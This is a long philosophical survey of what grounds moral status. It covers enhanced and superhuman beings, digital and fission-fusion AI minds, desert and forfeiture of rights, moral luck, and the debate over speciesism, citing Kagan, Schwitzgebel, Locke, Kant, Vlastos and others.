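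The visitors would also have a great deal to gain from judging themselves superior. Slaveholders were often just as sure of their superiority. When those who benefit from a claim cannot explain it to those who would suffer from it, their confidence is weak evidence, however clever they are. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who discussed a similar visit, thought humans could side with their own species, which is an appeal to group membership.

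### People with enhanced minds

Superior minds might also come from drugs, genetic changes or devices that improve human ones. Writers on enhancement use the terms "post-persons" and "supra-persons" for beings whose status would be higher than a person's.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubts that enhancement could produce beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people. He treats personhood as a threshold. Someone who can act on reasons and answer to others for what she does has full status, and doing these things better does not raise it. Buchanan also finds it hard to say what a higher status would consist of, since persons already have strong protection against being used for some greater benefit. He is more concerned that enhanced people would treat everyone else as inferior without justification.

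Even if ordinary people kept equal status, they might still lose some liberties that enhanced people have. A society of enhanced people could raise the standard of competence for driving or signing contracts so far that ordinary adults no longer met it. They would then be like children, who have full status but are not allowed to do many things that adults can.

However, we can say what a higher status would be, because few people think persons have absolute protection. Many who would forbid killing one person to save five would allow it to save a million. A being would have a higher status than a person if nobody could justify killing it to save fewer than ten million people.

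Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), takes the possibility of supra-persons seriously. If differences in psychological capacity explain why killing a person is worse than killing a dog, then killing a being whose capacities exceeded a person's by as much might be worse than killing a person. Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), argues that Buchanan has not ruled such beings out, and that their existence might make it easier to justify harming ordinary humans. Suppose again that one may kill a person only to save a million others. If each supra-person counted for ten persons, saving 100,000 supra-persons would be enough.

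Douglas nevertheless rejects this as an objection to enhancement. Ordinary humans might have less protection than before, but supra-persons would have more, so the overall distribution of protection need not be worse. An ordinary human might reply that a stranger's extra protection does not help her. But every birth also slightly reduces the protection of people already alive, since it adds someone for whose sake they might someday have to make a sacrifice, and nobody thinks this wrongs them.

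In *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013), Nicholas Agar agrees that post-persons are possible but argues that people should not risk creating them. His argument for their possibility is inductive. Stones have no moral status, beings that can feel have some, and persons have more, so it would be surprising if the series ended with the beings describing it. Humans cannot say what the next level requires, but Agar expects this, because beings that lack the capacities for a given status cannot describe them, just as a dog could not explain what makes someone a person.

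Two steps are a weak basis for an induction, and some series end. A defendant may go from suspect to charged to guilty, but there is no further stage. Agar's case against creating post-persons is more convincing because it depends only on a risk that they are possible. He describes them as morally needy, since their claims could require great sacrifices from ordinary persons. Nobody has a duty to create them, and not creating them wrongs no one. Parents also create needy beings, but a child's needs do not take precedence over everyone else's.

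### Schwitzgebel's three routes

Enhancement is only one way in which a superior being might come to exist. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, a post that appeared on his blog on 7 May 2026, distinguishes three routes by which any being might come to count for more than a human. (He uses "standing" for how much a being counts, which other writers call status.)

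The first route is to have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, reason, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. Schwitzgebel sees an obstacle in how people treat one another. They do not give moody people extra consideration for feeling more joy and misery than calm people, or give more rational people extra consideration for their reason. If this is because everyone above some threshold has equal status, a superhuman being would be an equal too. He sees two ways around this. The being might exceed humans by so much that the difference became one of kind, or it might have equal status but so much more at stake that its interests usually came first, as the utility monster's do.

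The first of these possibilities depends on what explains equality among humans. If the right to refuse surgery protects control over one's own body, a superhuman patient's right is equal to anyone else's. Carter's rule against ranking agents by their capacities also seems to cover superhuman agents. Kagan's explanation is that people would make mistakes with finer distinctions. This allows another level above persons, because nobody would overlook a gap as wide as the one between a person and a fish.

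The second route to higher status is a capacity that humans lack and cannot conceive. Schwitzgebel compares humans with sea turtles, which will never understand cryptocurrency. Turtles can perhaps feel pleasure and pain but cannot follow ethical norms, while humans can do both. Another being might have a further property, which he calls Z, that gave it a higher status than humans. Someone who thinks only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can deny that Z would make any difference. Pluralists, who think several capacities matter, have no clear reason to believe that humans have every capacity that matters.

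Schwitzgebel admits that he can present this possibility only in the abstract. It would be hard to act on, because humans could not tell a being that had Z from one that was lying or mistaken about having it. This gives humans a reason not to defer to any being that claims to have Z. But humans can reason even though turtles don't know it, so our inability to recognize Z doesn't show that Z is impossible.

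The third route is open to beings that cannot be counted individually. As Schwitzgebel wrote in 2015, most moral thinking assumes that the moral community consists of stable, separate individuals with roughly equal capacities. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines an artificial mind that violates this assumption. On Monday it is one individual. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand copies, which merge on Wednesday and keep all their memories. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the copies leave to lead separate lives. He calls such a being a fission-fusion monster.

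If every copy gets a vote, the monster can divide before an election and swing the result, but if the copies must share one vote, the 200 who have left will each have almost no say. Limiting how often such minds may divide would not help much. In the more recent *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel calculates that a limit of one division a year would still let their numbers double annually and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. He also points out that the utility monster is a problem for theories that add up welfare, while the fission-fusion monster is a problem for theories that rely on individual rights, which seemed to solve the first problem.

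This route does not clearly give any individual a higher status. If the thousand copies are a thousand persons, they outweigh one human just as a thousand humans would, and everyone still counts equally. The harder case is a huge mind, or a cluster of minds with overlapping parts, that does as much as several humans but does not divide cleanly into that many individuals. One could treat it as roughly that many people, or as a single being that counts for more than one human. The two approaches might lead to the same choice about whom to rescue, but they would differ over whether it should have one vote or several.

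### Digital minds as rivals and as equals

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe two ways in which artificial minds could have stronger claims to resources than humans. People might mass-produce minds that each need very little to live well, or they might build individual minds with a higher moral status or a greater ability to benefit from resources. An earlier draft of the paper called these minds digital "utility monsters". If, hypothetically, the resources that support one human could support a thousand digital minds with equally good lives, equal consideration would favour the digital minds, even if none of them was superior to a human in any respect.

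Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe and that naively respecting their interests could be disastrous for humanity. They suggest that sharing might avoid both. If digital minds received 99.99 percent of all resources and humans the rest, the outcome would be almost as good by utilitarian standards as giving digital minds everything. Humans might still be far richer than they are now, but only if digital minds had made the world enormously wealthier. Sharing also does not help when the thing at stake cannot be divided, such as the only place in a lifeboat.

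The same problem arises if sentience, rather than intelligence, is central to moral standing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that the combined interests of insects, or the interests of future AI systems, might then outweigh human interests.

In *Artificial Persons* (July 2026), the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar ask instead when an AI system would be humans' equal. They start from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, in which a sense of justice and a conception of the good are together necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. It would need to be only about as capable as an ordinary human in the relevant respects, but it would have to have both capacities stably over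 time. They doubt that present systems have these capacities and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately.

On this view a far more intelligent AI system would still be no more than an equal, because both it and humans would be over Rawls's line. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not conclude that it should have exactly the rights that humans have. They consider four responses:

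- add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account;
- abandon the account;
- give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans;
- accept them as persons, but reconsider what persons so different from one another owe each other.

They tentatively choose the last, because artificial persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. The fission-fusion monster shows why the third would be difficult.

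Schwitzgebel, by contrast, assumes that an AI system with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person. The disagreement is about whether thwarting a being's plans can wrong it if nothing ever feels good or bad to it. Kagan considers agency without feeling enough for some moral standing, which puts him closer to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. Their argument also has a limited purpose. Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people with different beliefs about minds and souls could share, and such an account may settle who should have a vote without settling whose death is worse.

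### Priority in a rescue and permission to harm

Even if some being had a higher status than humans, it would not follow that it could treat them however it liked. Higher status might mean that others should rescue the being first, or that they need a stronger justification for harming it. Neither implies that the being may use humans for its own purposes.

Suppose a firefighter can carry only one victim out of a burning house and ought to take a superhuman being rather than a woman. The fire kills the woman, and nobody has used her as a means to anything. But a surgeon who killed her to give the superhuman being her liver would be using her. People already make this distinction among humans. An ambulance crew may treat a child before a man of ninety, but nobody infers that the child's doctors may take the man's heart.

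A strict utilitarian would reject the distinction, because only total welfare matters to her and the woman dies in both cases. For anyone who believes in side constraints, permission to use humans needs a separate argument. Nozick's second status presupposes such an argument but does not include one.

Schwitzgebel asks whether humans ought to let superhuman AI systems be saved first, and whether humans ought to give up equal representation in government. Someone could accept the first and reject the second by drawing on Jefferson's remark that Newton's superior mind did not make him lord of anyone else. Higher status would not remove the right of self-defence either. A victim may fight back against a human attacker who has full moral status, and humans could resist a superhuman attacker on the same ground.

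### Seneca's rule and the being with no superior

Limits on what a superior being may do don't settle how it should treat those below it. The Roman philosopher Seneca addressed this question in Letter 47, a first-century letter about slaves. He advised his friend Lucilius to live with an inferior, meaning someone lower in rank and power, as he would want a superior to live with him. He reminded Lucilius that slaves come from the same stock as their masters and breathe, live and die as they do. Seneca wanted masters to talk and dine with their slaves but did not tell masters to free them, so his rule limits what the higher may do to the lower while leaving the ranking in place.

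In a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge credited a similar rule to the British statistician I. J. Good. Vinge called it the "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He admitted that it was hard to say what a powerful being would gain by following it.

Seneca imagined a master objecting that he had no master himself. He answered that the man was still young and might have one yet, since Hecuba, the queen of Troy, and Croesus, the king of Lydia, had both come under masters late in life. This was reasonable advice to a Roman, because war or an emperor's anger could suddenly ruin him.

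In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, the information systems scholar Jean-Paul Van Belle (2026) gives a similar answer for a sentient superintelligence, an artificial mind far more intelligent than any human. It might treat humans well in the hope that its own more advanced successor would do the same for it. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity", a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity". He is highly confident in the principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it or the others he proposes. He is equally confident that such a being would put its own needs above those of humans. Both could be true, since many people are kind to their dogs and still put themselves first. He has little confidence that greater sentience would make a being more moral, or that a superintelligence would favour humans for having created it.

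Hope for a successor's kindness gives a being a reason to be kind only if its own conduct affects how the successor behaves. The successor might never learn how its predecessor treated humans, or might not care. A superintelligence might also be able to prevent anything more powerful from being created. If it were certain never to have a superior, and too strong for humans to harm, neither Seneca's warning nor Van Belle's hope would give it any reason to restrain itself. Lincoln's argument against slavery has the same gap, because the person with the greatest intellect would never meet anyone who could claim him as a slave on the grounds of superior intellect.

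The rule can also bind a being that faces no threat, because it depends on what that being would want from a superior if it had one. A superintelligence with its own projects would presumably not want a stronger being to destroy them for convenience. If it thinks its projects would give the stronger being a reason to hold back, consistency requires it to accept that humans' projects give it a reason to hold back too. It could reply that its own projects matter and human ones do not, but it would then need to name a difference that justified this, and a stronger being might be able to name an equally good one against it. This argument would not persuade a being that did not care about consistency or that wanted nothing from anybody.

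Most humans know of no being that stands above them as they stand above pigs, and few treat pigs as they would want such a being to treat humans.

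## Ethical conduct as the ground

Suppose a visitor far cleverer than any human tortured people for amusement. On a graded capacity view, it would still have a higher status than its victims. Anyone who finds that hard to accept may think that how a being treats others matters more than how clever it is. That is the basic idea of the conduct view, but people can mean several things by it. Take a man who beats up a shopkeeper and goes to prison. Someone might hold any of these views about him:

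- He has no moral standing, because only kind beings have it.
- He has standing, but his status has fallen, so his interests count for less than other people's.
- He counts as much as anyone, but he has lost particular protections, such as his right to go where he likes for the next two years.

People who call a murderer an animal could mean any of these, and an argument for one need not support the others. A prison sentence takes away the murderer's freedom for a time, but it doesn't allow the prison dentist to treat him without anaesthetic.

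### Whether kindness gives a being standing

A newborn has not yet treated anyone well or badly. If only kind beings had standing, a nurse who let it starve would not wrong it. Even if being likely to grow up kind were enough, a newborn with a fatal illness would still have no standing.

It is unclear what would count as ethical conduct in animals. If conduct means the usual effects of their behaviour, a guide dog does well and a wolf that kills sheep does badly, even though the wolf has to eat meat and has no idea that sheep matter. Rain also helps farmers, but nobody thinks it has standing. If conduct means acting on some understanding of right and wrong, then most animals, and perhaps all of them, have none, and on this view setting fire to the guide dog would not wrong it. Experiments suggest that people do lower the standing of animals they regard as harmful, but this does not show that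 it is fair to treat the wolf this way.

The claim that standing comes only from good conduct is also circular. Conduct is kind or cruel because of what it does to beings that matter, which is why kicking a stone is neither. If two adults woke on an island having never done anything, neither would have earned any standing. If one then shared his water with the other, he would be giving it to someone who does not count, which is no better than pouring it on a rock. The act would earn him nothing, so neither man could ever begin to acquire standing.

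A defender could say that sharing the water was kind simply because the other man was thirsty. That would make his thirst a reason to help him for his own sake, before he had done anything to deserve it, so he would already have moral standing. Something other than conduct therefore has to ground standing first, and conduct can at most adjust what follows from that standing. Braus's theory fits this pattern, since it combines conduct with the capacity to suffer.

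Kant and Rawls require only a capacity for morality, so they do not base standing on conduct either. A swindler has that capacity if he understands what he owes his victims.

### Merit and worth

Even if conduct cannot give a being moral standing, it might raise or lower that being's status. The philosopher Gregory Vlastos argued against this in "Justice and Equality" (1962), which distinguishes a person's merit from their worth. Merit covers the qualities for which people grade one another, including skill, intelligence and good character. Worth is the value someone has as an individual, regardless of those grades. Vlastos held that all people have equal worth, even though they differ greatly in merit.

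In one of his examples, a parent who is fond of a child only when it does well doesn't really love the child. In another, a passer-by who can save a drowning man doesn't first need to find out whether the man is a good person, because she owes help to anyone in that position.

Vlastos also imagined that a New Yorker receives a credible death threat and the police spend a hundred times the usual amount guarding him. They spend more because he has the same right to safety as his neighbours, and his costs more to protect. A visitor from Mars might wrongly infer that he has unusual merit or a greater right to safety than his neighbours.

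People can have equal worth however much they differ in merit, because calling them equal means that they are alike in at least one respect, not in all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A kind person may earn more praise, trust and friendship than a cruel one without earning a larger share of basic protection. Vlastos supported equal worth by claiming that one person's well-being and freedom are as valuable as anyone else's. Someone who thinks that a villain's well-being matters less will reject that premise. The examples show how often people act on the premise, but they do not prove it.

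### The saint and the villain

Many people believe that the good deserve to be happier than the wicked. The British philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two universes with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. He thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he counted happiness "in proportion to merit" as one of four goods that people should promote, alongside pleasure, virtue and knowledge.

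Kagan works out this idea in detail in *The Geometry of Desert* (2005), a lecture he later expanded into a book of the same name (2012). He begins with an explosion that injures two factory workers, Amos and Boris. They are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither was to blame, it seems right to flip a coin. If Boris caused the explosion by carelessness, Kagan thinks most people would give the dose to Amos.

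One way to express this is to multiply a benefit by a number that falls as a person's guilt rises. Suppose a treatment would add 10 units to the well-being of either a saint or a villain. Kagan gives a blameless person a multiplier of 1 and suggests 0.3 for someone significantly vicious. Treating the saint then does 10 units of good and treating the villain does 3, so the saint should get the treatment. If the villain would gain 40 units, he should get it instead, because 40 × 0.3 is 12, which is more than 10.

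Kagan's "moderates" believe that nobody deserves to suffer, so they want the villain to be treated too if there is enough for both. Retributivists believe that sufficiently vicious people deserve to suffer, so the multiplier for such people is negative. If it is –0.3, treating the villain would make things 3 units worse, and it would be better to throw the second dose away.

A fixed negative multiplier implies that the more a villain suffers, the better, and Kagan rejects this. He proposes that each person deserves a particular level of well-being, and that having less or more than this is worse from the standpoint of desert. Who should receive a benefit then depends on how well off each person already is. Suppose the saint deserves 80 units and has 90, while the villain deserves 20 and has 10 (invented figures). Another 10 units would take the saint further above what she deserves but would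 bring the villain exactly to what he deserves, so the villain should have them. If both already have exactly what they deserve and one must lose 10 units, Kagan thinks it better that the villain lose them.

Deserving less is different from having a lower status, though these multipliers resemble the weights in Kagan's theory of animals. A low status reduces the importance of everything that happens to a being, but it never makes an animal's pain good. If a person deserves less, the target for his well-being is lower, but reaching it may matter as much for him as for anyone. Kagan calls this view attractive and says that under it "everyone matters equally" in one crucial sense.

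Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, instead thinks it better to give a saint the full reward she deserves than to do the same for someone slightly virtuous, and better to give Hitler the pain he deserves than to do the same to someone slightly vicious. On this view, desert matters most for the best and worst people and least for those in between. This does not rank people by status either, since nobody would conclude that Hitler had a higher status than an ordinary person.

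One can also accept Kagan's judgement about the painkiller without believing that well-being should match virtue. In *Moving Mountains* (2017), the philosopher Victor Tadros suggests that factors other than desert better explain Kagan's cases. If Boris caused the explosion, it may seem fair that he should be the one to suffer from a danger he created. That factor disappears if lightning caused the explosion and Boris is a worse man than Amos only because he cheated his brother out of an inheritance years ago. The case for giving Amos the painkiller then looks much weaker. The Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers likewise allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treatment first, so an army doctor must treat a badly wounded enemy before a comrade with a scratch.

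A believer in desert could reply that doctors ignore it only because they are bad at judging it and have no time to try. This may be part of the reason. But even if a doctor knew all about the inheritance, it would still seem wrong for her to make Boris wait.

Kagan also suggests that desert should replace equality as an ideal. According to *Should Desert Replace Equality?*, he argues that people prefer to help whoever is worse off partly because they assume that most people are about equally deserving. Vlastos would say that people have equal claims even when they are not equally deserving. The philosopher Saul Smilansky proposes a way to combine the two ideas in his review of *The Geometry of Desert* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Everyone would be entitled to a baseline without earning it, and anyone who departed from it would have to show that the person affected deserved better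 or worse. Conduct would then affect how people fare, but a person who had not yet done anything would already have a full claim.

### Locke and the beast of prey

A man imprisoned for beating a shopkeeper loses his protection against confinement, whatever he deserves over his life as a whole. The English philosopher John Locke gave the best-known account of how wrongdoing can have this effect in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He imagined people living without a government but under a law of nature, which they can know by reason and which forbids them to harm one another. Locke wrote that someone who breaks this law abandons the principles of human nature and becomes a "noxious creature". He argued that anyone may destroy a murderer like "a lion or a tyger", with whom people can have no society or security. He also held that a person may kill someone who is set on killing him, for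 the same reason that he may kill a wolf.

Taken literally, the comparison gives the aggressor no more protection than a wild animal, but Locke did not apply it consistently. He held that punishment must be proportionate to the offence and serve only reparation and restraint. It should be severe enough to make the crime "an ill bargain", give the offender cause to repent and deter others. Even where there are no courts, the victim's right to destroy an aggressor ends when the aggressor offers peace and makes amends. None of these limits applies to killing a wolf, so Locke's aggressor still has some of the claims of a person.

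The comparison also confuses two reasons for killing, danger and wrongdoing. A wolf is dangerous but has done nothing wrong, so it cannot have forfeited anything, whereas a murderer in a locked cell has done wrong but may no longer endanger anyone. People may also defend themselves against a blameless attacker, such as a sleepwalker with an axe. Being allowed to kill an attacker in self-defence therefore does not show that he has become wicked or lost his moral standing.

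### What wrongdoers forfeit

The American philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman revived the idea of forfeiture, the loss of a right through one's own wrongdoing, in a 2012 article and a later book. He starts from the fact that locking someone in a cell for five years would normally violate her rights. Philosophers usually justify punishment by its aims, such as deterring crime, but a good aim does not make every means permissible. Jailing an innocent woman would wrong her even if it deterred crime. According to the Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight Kit Wellman*, he holds that punishment is permissible if and only if the wrongdoer has forfeited her right against it by culpably violating other people's rights or trying to.

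Rosebury, in *Offenders' Forfeited Right*, objects that this shows at most that the offender cannot reasonably complain. A bicycle thief is in a poor position to protest when someone steals his bicycle, but that does not make the theft right. Forfeiture removes one objection to punishing someone, but punishing them still requires a good reason.

It is also hard to say how much an offender forfeits. The simplest rule is that he loses the right he violated, so a kidnapper loses his right to liberty. But then a torturer would lose his right not to be tortured, and many people believe that nobody may torture him. The rule also doesn't explain why an imprisoned burglar should lose his vote, as he does in some countries. Miller (2012), in *Are Human Rights Conditional*, finds that the two sides in the dispute over prisoners' votes disagree about which crimes are grave enough to forfeit the right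 to vote, but seem to accept that some are. Locke went much further and thought that a man who had forfeited his life could be enslaved, because a master who may justly kill him does him no injury by making him work instead.

A forfeited right must also return at some point. If a burglar lost his right to liberty for ever, releasing him would be a favour, and jailing him again for the same burglary would not wrong him. If the right returns once he has served a proportionate sentence, the theory needs an independent account of what is proportionate. It must also deal with a burglar who escapes arrest, repays his victims and lives honestly for forty years. Locke's condition of peace and reparation suggests that he has recovered his right, but many legal systems would still let a court punish him.

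A theory of forfeiture must also explain who may act on it. Locke thought that where there is no government, everyone may punish an offender, because everyone has an interest in upholding the law of nature. He thought only the injured person may claim reparation, which a magistrate cannot waive even when he pardons the crime. *The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* instead gives the victim a special position because the wrong frees her from having to respect the wrongdoer's authority in return. Neither account easily explains what is wrong with a vigilante who locks a burglar in his cellar for exactly as long as a court would have jailed him.

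One could say that the burglar has lost only his right against lawful punishment after a fair trial, and that he keeps his rights against everyone else. This matches how modern law treats him, but it makes the loss quite narrow. Medieval English law, by contrast, took away nearly all of an outlaw's protection. It described him as bearing a wolf's head, and anyone who met him could kill him.

### Kant on respect for the vicious

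Kant held that no crime, however terrible, could deprive a person of all moral standing. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that even a vicious man, whose deeds make him unworthy of respect, is still owed the minimum of respect due to any human being. He therefore ruled out punishments such as having a man torn apart by dogs or cutting off his nose and ears. He also warned against treating a wrongdoer as if he had no moral worth. That would imply that the wrongdoer could never improve, and Kant thought that a moral being never entirely loses its disposition to good.

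Kant still favoured harsh punishment. He insisted that murderers must die, and in the same book he allowed the state to make a criminal the property of another person, who could use the criminal's labour but not take his life or maim him. This is hard to reconcile with Kant's rule against using anyone merely as a means. The respect he thought criminals were owed protects them from very little, but it does mean that some treatment is wrong no matter what they have done.

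Kant's second argument works best for wrongdoers who could have acted better. Its implications are less clear for someone who can't understand moral reasons at all because of a brain disorder. He would be less to blame, so it would be strange if he had less protection than a murderer who knew what he was doing. Sentience could still give him standing, as it does for a newborn, and so could equal worth in Vlastos's sense.

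### What conduct has over intelligence

Even if conduct cannot be the source of standing, it is more relevant than intelligence to what others owe a being. Moral protections exist to keep beings from harm, and how someone treats others directly affects whether they are harmed. If a mathematician poisons his neighbours, they have a reason to restrain him, and his intelligence makes him more dangerous without entitling him to any privilege.

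Virtue is also harder than intelligence to use as a justification for exploiting others. Someone who exploited those less virtuous than himself would be treating them badly and so would become less virtuous, whereas exploiting the less intelligent does not reduce the exploiter's intelligence. Lincoln's argument against slavery also applies to differences in virtue.

Despite these arguments, a good person could still claim something milder, such as the first dose of painkiller. But being good does not enable anyone to enforce such a claim, unless virtue is itself a kind of strength, as some ancient philosophers thought.

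### Luck

Few people would blame someone for what was entirely beyond his control, but luck affects conduct in several ways. Hurka describes two men who each shoot at an intended victim, but only one of them hits and kills his target. The law punishes the killer more severely, although he is no more vicious than the man who missed. If status depended on the results of conduct, chance events such as a gust of wind could lower it.

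Judging people by their intentions would treat the two gunmen alike, but circumstances also affect what people intend. In his essay "Moral Luck", the American philosopher Thomas Nagel described an officer in a Nazi concentration camp who might have lived a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who did live such a life in Argentina, might have become a camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Judging both men by what they would have done in the same situation would require knowledge that nobody has, and it would mean condemning the man in Argentina for crimes he never committed.

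Luck also shapes character, since people are no more responsible for being born with a calm temper than with a quick mind. Social conditions matter too. *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2018) argues that one cannot settle who is criminally accountable without considering whether society distributes its benefits and burdens fairly, and concludes that criminal accountability is not a matter of individual desert.

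Luck most weakens the idea that conduct changes a person's status, because a lower status is a judgement on the whole person. Bad luck may explain much of what someone does, and taking away a particular protection can still sometimes be justified. If a violent childhood has made a man dangerous, other people may still have to stop him to protect themselves, but that gives them no reason to care less when he has a toothache.

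### Disagreement and biased judges

Ranking beings by conduct requires a standard of good conduct, and people disagree about what that is. Under American law before the Civil War, someone who helped slaves escape was a criminal, and many slaveholders considered such people wicked. A utilitarian may admire a lie that saves lives, while Kant condemned lying even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Two honest judges could therefore rank the same person very differently. They would disagree less if people forfeited moral standing only for murder or assault, because nearly every moral code condemns those.

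Even people who share a standard of ethical conduct may be unable to combine a person's good and bad acts into one overall judgment. Smilansky raises this problem in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews against Kagan's graphs, which represent all of a person's virtue and vice as a single value. Someone who has been both very cruel and very generous could receive the same value as someone who has done little of either. Smilansky doubts that the two are morally alike, because perhaps no amount of generosity can fully make up for great cruelty, especially when it benefits someone other than the victim.

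People who rank others may also gain from the ranking. Locke acknowledged that if everyone may punish offenders, self-love will make people partial to themselves and their friends, while ill nature, passion and revenge will lead them to punish others too severely. His remedy was government, though not absolute monarchy, since a king who answers to nobody is also a judge in his own case. Courts reduce the danger by deciding whether someone committed a particular act, letting the accused challenge the evidence, and limiting the penalty. No comparable procedure exists for deciding that someone's whole life, or a whole people, counts for less.

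The danger is greatest in war, when each side has a strong motive to call the other wicked and treat it as having no claims. Locke's theory of slavery was open to this abuse. It applied only to aggressors captured in a just war, and he wrote that a father's crimes cannot forfeit his children's freedom. Yet defenders of the Atlantic slave trade claimed that its victims were lawful captives. Locke had also invested in the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved men, women and children to the Americas.

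## Species and group membership as the ground

A newborn, a woman with advanced dementia and a convicted murderer all belong to the human species, whatever their intellect or character, so no self-interested judge has to decide how clever or good they are. This makes the membership view attractive to anyone worried about ranking people by mind or conduct. But people have also given moral weight to belonging to a race or a nation, so defenders of the view have to explain why the human species is a better group to choose.

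Philosophers have offered four explanations of why being human matters morally. One is that it matters in itself, and another is that it matters because humans are by nature rational. Others appeal to the life that humans share, and Bernard Williams appealed to loyalty.

### The charge of speciesism

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in a leaflet he circulated in Oxford in 1970, and Singer made it famous in his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer compares speciesism with racism. A white racist gives more weight to a white man's pain than to a black man's, although skin colour has no bearing on how much a burn hurts. Singer thinks someone who gives a pig's pain less weight because it is a pig makes the same mistake.

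Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, replied that people do not treat animals differently just because they have fur and feathers. Men who kept women out of schools falsely claimed that women could not benefit from education, but the same claim about cows is true. She thought it morally relevant that humans are responsible for what they do, can treat others fairly in return, and want to direct their own lives. If rats carry disease into a house and bite the children, nobody can persuade the rats that they are being unjust.

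Singer accepts that such differences can justify different treatment, but denies that they make equal pain count for less. Steinbock disagrees. She would admire a Catholic charity that fed starving children of every faith, first come, first served, but would feel quite differently about someone who applied the same policy to children and dogs. She concludes that a minimum level of intelligence can entitle a being to greater consideration.

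Some humans are less intelligent than some animals, so this capacity view faces the argument from species overlap. Steinbock doubted that anyone would find a concrete, relevant difference that justified experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of a human with less capacity for reasoning. She appealed to a special obligation toward disabled people, who depend on others, and to the thought "That could be me". In her view, nobody can sensibly think that they might have been born a monkey. She was unsure whether her horror at experiments on disabled people was a moral emotion at all.

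Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), drew a different contrast with racism. Few racists thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims helped to keep the system going. People who say "it's a human being" usually mean it as the whole reason. They do not add that humans have literature and technology, and it is hard to see how those bear on whether one may eat a pig.

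Williams admitted that this does not clear people of prejudice. A critic could say the prejudice is so deep that nobody can suggest a reason for it. Williams also pointed out that a man is already prejudiced if he thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them, because women have their own views on how everyone should live together. How humans should treat animals is the only question there could be about them, since animals cannot argue. This explains why humans have to decide for animals, but it does not show that humans may decide in their own favour.

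### Being human as such

In the simplest version of the membership view, whether a being is human settles its moral standing. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* describes a lecture in which Kagan used Superman to argue that hardly anyone believes this. Superman belongs to another species, and nobody thinks he matters less because of it. Being human therefore does not seem necessary for full moral status, though it might still be sufficient.

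If belonging to the human species is sufficient for moral standing, something about being human must matter morally. McMahan (2005) notes in *Our Fellow Creatures* that biologists define a species by ancestry, genes or the capacity to interbreed. None of these seems to be a reason to give someone's pain more weight. If a doctor discovered that an otherwise ordinary patient had genes so unusual that he belonged to a separate species, she would be unlikely to think his pain mattered less.

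People also disagree about when membership begins. Opponents of abortion often argue that every human being has a right to life, that a human embryo is a human being, and that it therefore has a right to life. Singer rejects the first premise unless "human being" means a self-aware person. Williams preferred to reject the second, because he thought an embryo is human but not yet a human being, just as a cow's embryo is not yet a cow. The philosopher Jonathan Glover made a similar point when he told an opponent of abortion that he would have a complaint if someone promised him a chicken dinner and served him an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

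Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argued that Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, although Kagan had long found the charge compelling. *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* (DeGrazia, 2016) explains Kagan's point that Singer also leaves out some interests. A plant seems to have an interest in getting water, but Singer counts only the interests of sentient beings, and Kagan could see no justification for this except an appeal to intuition. If Singer may rely on intuition here, a speciesist could claim to rely on the intuition that humans count for more.

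DeGrazia doubts that plants have interests. A car runs better with oil, and going without oil damages it, but nobody thinks this harms the car. The same may be true of a plant without water. Singer can also explain why he draws the line at sentience, since nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, but it is harder to explain why a being's pain should matter less because it has different ancestors.

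Jaquet (2022), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's criticism as a dilemma between two readings of the principle of equal consideration. On the first, equal pains count equally no matter what else is true of the people in pain. This reading faces counterexamples, as the injured factory workers Amos and Boris can illustrate. Boris's carelessness could not count against him, and many people think it should. On the second, equal pains count equally only when there is no relevant difference between the sufferers. A speciesist can accept this and say that species is a relevant difference, so Singer's argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

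A speciesist has to say what makes species membership morally relevant. Kagan argues that speciesism is not a mere prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reports that many philosophers found his argument deeply unsatisfactory, and defends the same conclusion with a different argument. But people can reach false beliefs honestly, so an unprejudiced speciesist may still be wrong.

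### The kind argument

The kind argument links species to something that more obviously matters. The American philosopher Carl Cohen used it in a 1986 article defending medical experiments on animals. He wrote that people whose disabilities prevent them from acting as moral agents are still members of the moral community, because "The issue is one of kind." McMahan traces the argument to a 1967 essay by Stanley Benn and finds versions of it in the work of John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon.

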